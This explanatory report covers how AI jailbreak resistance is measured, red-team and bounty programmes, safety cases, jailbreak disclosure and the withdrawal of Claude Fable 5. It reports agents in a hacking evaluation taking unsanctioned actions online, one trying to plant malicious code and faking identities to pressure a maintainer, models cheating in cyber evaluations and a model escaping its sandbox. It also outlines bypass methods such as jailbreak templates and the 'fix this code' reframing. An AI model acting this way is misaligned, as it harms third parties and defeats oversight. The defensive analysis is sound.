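When all n attempts at an attack fail, the rule of three approximates the upper limit on its success rate as 3/n. Three hundred failed attempts give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give a limit of 0.1%. The attempts have to be independent, so sending ten emails a hundred times each provides little evidence of how the system would handle an eleventh email.

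The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and criminals don't choose their attacks at random. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about tests of what models can do. A success shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, and a score can be used to predict its performance on other tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far either result applies in a different setting.

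### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The same statistics apply to the most prominent models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the non-profit FAR.AI, compares models from four developers. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Each combination is a template into which software can insert any harmful request.

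The researchers drew 1,000 templates at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled another 500. A template counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, or hacking.

Trying every template on all 360 requests with four models would have taken more than two million runs. The team therefore first tried each template on only eight requests per domain. It tested the templates that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, and tested those that passed again on the full set of 72.

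| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random templates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's templates, even though the expert had not tailored those to any particular model.

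### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the averages in the table by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that they spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it.

They therefore also modelled an attacker who tests templates one at a time on eight requests each, then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of attempts per template, times the number of templates needed to find one that works, with an adjustment for near-duplicate templates.

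The two methods can give very different costs. For hacking requests to Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24, while the modelled attacker would spend $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the costs. Both assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of building it.

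None of the 1,000 random templates was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, the share in the whole collection is probably below 0.3% for each model. But the collection has 100 million templates, so it could still contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert templates are further evidence of the models' strength, but they can't be added to this calculation because they aren't a random sample.

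FAR.AI uses the limit to estimate that an attacker with its method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The minimum is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing, so it seems to depend more on the size of the search than on the strength of any particular model. An attacker with a better method might spend much less.

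### Mistakes in the grading

An answer counted as a successful attack only if three automated graders rated it compliant, relevant and detailed enough. FAR.AI's staff judged 600 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on 89% of them. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of successful attacks.

Those misses matter because the graders must count a template as successful on 75% of requests for it to qualify as universal. If they missed the same share of every template's successes, a template would have to work on about 98% of requests to qualify. In biology they missed a third, so even a template that worked every time would average only 67%. The miss rate must vary between templates, since ten of the expert's templates did qualify in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence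 of safety than it seems.

Undetected successful jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The hand-checked answers included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, and staff found no successful jailbreaks among them after a second review. However, both are earlier models than the two in the table.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair criticism of the counts, since Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and on topic, but not whether they were correct or would help anybody build a weapon. The outside experts who reviewed the more technical requests also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were.

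But differences in severity don't explain why Gemini answered requests that two competitors refused under the same attacks. FAR.AI can reasonably conclude that Google had left Gemini open to known kinds of attack, even if it can't say how much harm would result.

A model can have no universal jailbreaks and still give some harmful answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against the strongest models.

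Rankings also go out of date. In August, the security company F5, like FAR.AI, placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among the models on its own leaderboard (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, 2026). F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since put a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place. F5's test differs from FAR.AI's, so this doesn't show that FAR.AI's templates have stopped working on Grok.

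### Hours of expert effort

AISI measures how long its experts need to break a model's guardrails. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The red team found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. Breaking the first model took ten minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

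The improvement seems to come from companies' work on safeguards rather than from models becoming more intelligent. In a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. By the time of the report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Progress is also uneven within a single model. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A buyer who hears that a model withstood hours of attack should ask what kind of misuse the attackers were attempting.

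In the spring of 2026, AISI's red team took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven hours for the earlier model, because that test was about biology.

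Davies calls time a rough measure. The time needed depends on the testers' skill and on which attacks they already know, and a criminal who obtains a finished jailbreak needs only minutes to use it. AISI may also have advantages that criminals lack. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and let it read the safety monitors' reasoning and switch off individual defences.

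GPT-5.5 has been through both kinds of test. FAR.AI tried its 1,500 templates on the model a couple of months after AISI's jailbreak and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including hacking. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so AISI's attack may no longer have worked. But at $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum. That minimum applies to only one kind of search, and a skilled person may be able to find a jailbreak for less.

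### Bounties and outside evaluators

A bug bounty attracts testers a company would not have thought to hire, and the company pays them only for the vulnerabilities they find. Anthropic, for example, used bounties to test its classifiers.

A bounty with no winners may mean that the system is strong or that few capable people tried. Suppose a skilled tester expects a 5% chance of winning $15,000 after 40 hours of work. The expected reward is $750, or less than $19 an hour, and most skilled testers can earn more elsewhere. As a system gets stronger, the prize has to rise to keep attracting them. The company should also record how many people took part and how long they spent, because without those numbers a lack of reports is weak evidence that the system is secure.

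Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a good result. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also gave outside testers different versions of the model, including ones without safety training, and used their findings when deciding on the launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" in Fable 5.1. Grading jailbreaks by severity partly answers Shah's objection, but here the developer is also judging how serious its own model's failures are.

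Evaluators also depend on developers for access. AISI has no regulatory power and doesn't receive information about how leading models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking OpenAI's final fix. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether the fix worked.

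A bank that receives a supplier's test report should check that the report covers the version on offer, with the guardrails the bank will get. It should also ask who chose the attacks, how many attempts they made, and whether anyone retested the model after the last fix.

### From test results to a safety case

Test results don't show how much risk remains once people start using a system. A safety case is meant to address this limitation. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. The argument divides a claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence.

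The bank might claim that planted instructions can't cost it more than £4,000 in refunds before somebody stops them. The argument could go like this:

1. The refund software allows no more than £2,000 of automatic refunds a day. Engineers confirmed this by sending it commands that exceeded the limit.
2. Staff review the refunds every morning, so an attack can use up at most two days' allowance before they see it.
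3. Staff can turn off the refund tool within minutes, and they have rehearsed doing so.

The 1,000 failed attack emails suggest that such losses will be rare, but the £4,000 limit doesn't depend on them.

Writing the argument down also makes it easier to find the weak step. Here it is the second, because a fraudulent refund may look just like an honest one. Staff could review it without noticing anything wrong, and the losses would continue. A list of test scores would not have shown this problem. The bank needs another check, such as asking shops to confirm a sample of the duplicate charges.

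A developer can't cap the harm from a dangerous answer at £2,000, so its argument that the system is protected against misuse has to rely more on testing. The developer must estimate how many people would attempt something terrible, how many would get past the guardrails before giving up or losing their accounts, and how much the answers would help them. AISI published an example safety case for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

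Red teaming provides evidence for only part of that argument. A 40-fold increase in the effort needed for a jailbreak doesn't mean a 40-fold reduction in harm, because the extra effort might deter nearly everyone who acts on impulse but hardly anyone in a patient, well-funded group. The developer also has to say how quickly it would detect a successful jailbreak, since an attack that took seven hours to find could keep working for months.

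Some safety cases argue instead that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. These depend on tests that bring out everything the model can do. AISI found that standard evaluations can underestimate agents by limiting how much computing power they can use. In July 2026 it also reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A score may therefore not measure the intended skill, so somebody has to read the record of what the model did.

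### When a test reaches real systems

Testing an agent with hacking skills can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also being tested when it uploaded the harmful package to PyPI.

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

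In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, involved such actions. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

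AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Some runs had a faulty task description that made the task appear impossible within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

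Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* presents the incident as a sign of lax safeguards around testing. AISI's own account largely supports this, as AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models became more capable.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its hacking exercises, and staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made some security changes and had more to do.

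Anthropic responded partly by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cyber evaluations. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 also reports that during an outside partner's test, the model used a flaw in its isolated environment to read files beyond that environment. Anthropic rated this incident as low severity.

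Testers can use simulations to study some of this behaviour without risking real systems. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The bank's assistant is much less capable of hacking, but a careless test could still issue real refunds or email real customers. The test copy should have invented customers, a dummy refund system and no connection to outside addresses. Testers should count any attempt to contact an outside address as a failure.

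## What happens when a weakness comes to light?

When a tester, a customer or a stranger finds a weakness, somebody has to report it. The company's staff must then reproduce it, judge how serious it is, contain it, repair it, test the repair and tell the people it affects. Software companies have handled bugs this way for decades. In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how well the same process works for guardrails. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards, but several questions they left open became practical problems within a year.

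The table compares a bug on the imaginary bank's website, which lets one customer open another's statements, with a jailbreak that gets a model to write a working attack.

| Step | Bug on the bank's website | Jailbreak of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Many firms publish an address for reports | The developer may have no channel, or may exclude jailbreaks from it |
| Reproduce | The same request gives the same result | The same prompt may work only occasionally, or on only one version of the model |
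| Rate severity | An established scoring system exists | No agreed scale exists, and the harm depends on who uses the answer |
| Contain | Take the page offline | Block similar requests, including honest ones |
| Repair | Add the missing check | Retrain the model or a classifier, which lowers the success rate |
| Retest | Repeat the request and confirm that it fails | Repeat it many times in new wordings, and check that harmless requests still get through |
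| Notify | Publish the details once the fix is in place | Details may help attackers reword the prompt or use it on other companies' models |

### Reporting and reproducing a jailbreak

Many people who find a weakness in an AI system have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors for *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic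 reply.

The NCSC and AISI also warned that opening a reporting channel could create considerable work in sorting and managing reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define what counts as a success, fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting the public, and give each report a unique ID. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* says that developers without mature security management should build it before opening a channel, because they may otherwise mishandle the reports they get.

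Jailbreaks are hard to reproduce because the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a prompt works on one attempt in twenty, engineers who try it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.95¹⁰), and they might reject a genuine report. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They also need the exact model version, system prompt and earlier conversation, so the NCSC and AISI recommend tools that let finders copy and share all of this.

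### Repairing it and publishing the details

Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, because a classifier trained on a few examples may catch most rewordings, but nobody can list every member of the class and confirm that all of them now fail. Retraining isn't always enough. CyberScoop describes a universal jailbreak, found during Anthropic's work with government testers, so severe that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

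Someone who finds a software bug traditionally gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. The deadline pressures the company, and publication warns everyone else who might have the same bug. A jailbreak is riskier to publish because it might still work in a slightly different form or on a competitor's model. But if the finder keeps it secret, the competitor may never hear of it. For this reason, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, treats universal jailbreaks as problems for several companies to coordinate on, not bugs in one company's product.

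The bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks mostly require secrecy. Anthropic's programme forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every developer at once. An American centre called CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws.

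Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably gain work and influence from such a system. But the programmes' own terms support the complaint about confidentiality, and the proposed compromise would protect the dangerous details roughly as well as the present rules. Anthropic already runs something similar for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other companies and publish after agreeing the timing. Anthropic set up that channel after a single report led to the withdrawal of its best model.

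### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was open to everyone, while Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards, according to media reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

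Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs Luta Security, read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

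At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control order barring all foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everybody. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier.

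The government argued that Fable was on public sale with abilities beyond those of any other model, and that somebody had now got round its safeguards. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the technique, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

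The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts may be accurate. Ninety minutes is too short to train and test a new classifier, and a company that thought the problem minor would be reluctant to withdraw its best product.

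In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), Anthropic described the technique as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company says later tests supported this, with several weaker models finding the same flaws and every model it tried able to write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over jailbreaks this narrow would stop every leading developer from releasing anything.

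Moussouris went further and argued that the technique was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to fix code, explain the fix and test it. She said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

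Fable refused one request but complied with another that revealed much the same information, so the researchers did get past a guardrail. Anthropic says they obtained ordinary defensive work that the classifier blocked only as a safety margin. The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was, but that evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose, and the government has not published its own.

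The fix bears out part of Moussouris's prediction. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so that one technique could be fixed. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If so, the new classifier probably denied attackers very little while interrupting honest programmers more often.

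### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a company or government should act. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by adding up its scores for four properties.

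| Property | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

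If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is unlikely soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, and one that produces a textbook example of SQL injection would be CJS-0.

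A jailbreak's score depends on the date. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, but it can hide a shared problem. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company can score its own jailbreak low because attackers could get that help from the other four.

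Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, which raises its severity score. A finder who goes public after months of silence from a developer has therefore made the weakness more severe by the developer's own measure. The higher score is a reasonable description of the danger, but it shouldn't be used to blame the finder for the developer's delay.

Amazon's technique would apparently be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic helped write the scale that would then clear its own withdrawn model, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring. Amazon also helped draft the scale, which reduces this conflict of interest a little, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but ask for independent experts to hear appeals. The scale covers only help with hacking, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak that produces instructions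 for a biological weapon.

### When a repair is not enough

A developer that can't fix a weakness quickly can restrict the model, withdraw it or hold back the next model. Restricting the model does the least damage to honest users. To do this, the developer can turn off one tool, send risky requests to a weaker model, or limit an ability to vetted users, as in the trusted access schemes.

Withdrawing a model stops misuse through the developer's own service, but it also takes the model away from defenders. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Developers also cannot withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

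Holding a model back avoids that disruption, because nobody depends on it yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had delayed some launches as a result, and had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

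The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay, though some news reports conflated the two. Unlike the training delay, the release pause has no set end date. It ends when Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough, and the passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify a required catch rate or false positive rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company has met its standard or lowered it. Still, the decision is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost because its guardrails are too weak, without waiting for a government order.

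### Who must be told, and how soon

The main AI laws require companies to report certain incidents, and their deadlines range from one day to fifteen.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
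| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, from 1 January 2027 |

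Article 73, like Article 15, will start to have practical effect in December 2027. In the EU, reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office and reports on high-risk systems go to national regulators. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

These duties mostly apply only after harm has occurred, but a guardrail weakness can be serious before it has harmed anyone. Nobody has shown that Amazon's technique hurt anyone, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report it under any of the four. California's law covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the EU code gives a developer five days to report the theft. Anthropic has since promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, but that promise is voluntary.

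The bank is more likely to have duties under older laws. In Britain and the EU, it must tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too. A bank in the EU must also send its financial supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying a computer incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

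### An incident plan for the bank's assistant

Suppose a researcher emails the bank on a Friday evening to say that text in a payment description made the assistant issue a refund nobody had requested. The security manager could have agreed on the following plan before launch.

1. **Receive the report.** The bank publishes an address for reports, which someone checks at weekends, and says what researchers may test. NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* includes a basic policy that the bank can adapt.
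2. **Contain it within 15 minutes.** The person on duty turns off the refund tool without asking permission. If customers' records may be leaking, the whole assistant goes off and staff take over.
3. **Save the evidence within an hour.** Staff keep the prompts, answers, tool calls and model version, stop any automatic deletion, and replace any API key that may have leaked.
4. **Reproduce and rate it by the next day.** Engineers try the attack at least 59 times on the test copy and search the logs for earlier victims. They rate it by how much money could leave before someone stops it, whose records it exposes, and whether a stranger could repeat it.
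5. **Notify.** Legal staff start the 72-hour clock when the bank learns that personal data may have leaked, and don't wait for the investigation to finish. The security manager tells the model's supplier, which may have other customers with the same weakness.
6. **Repair and retest.** The bank tightens the refund software first, then adjusts its detectors. It reruns the full test set, including honest complaints, before the executive in charge allows refunds again.
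7. **Close the report.** The bank refunds any customer who lost money, tells the researcher what it changed and agrees when they may publish.

The plan should also cover losing access to the model. Fable's users lost access on a Friday evening through no fault of their own, because of an American order that a British bank could not have reversed. The bank should keep a second supplier's model tested against the same attacks. It should also rehearse the switch, with staff answering the customers the assistant can't serve in the meantime.
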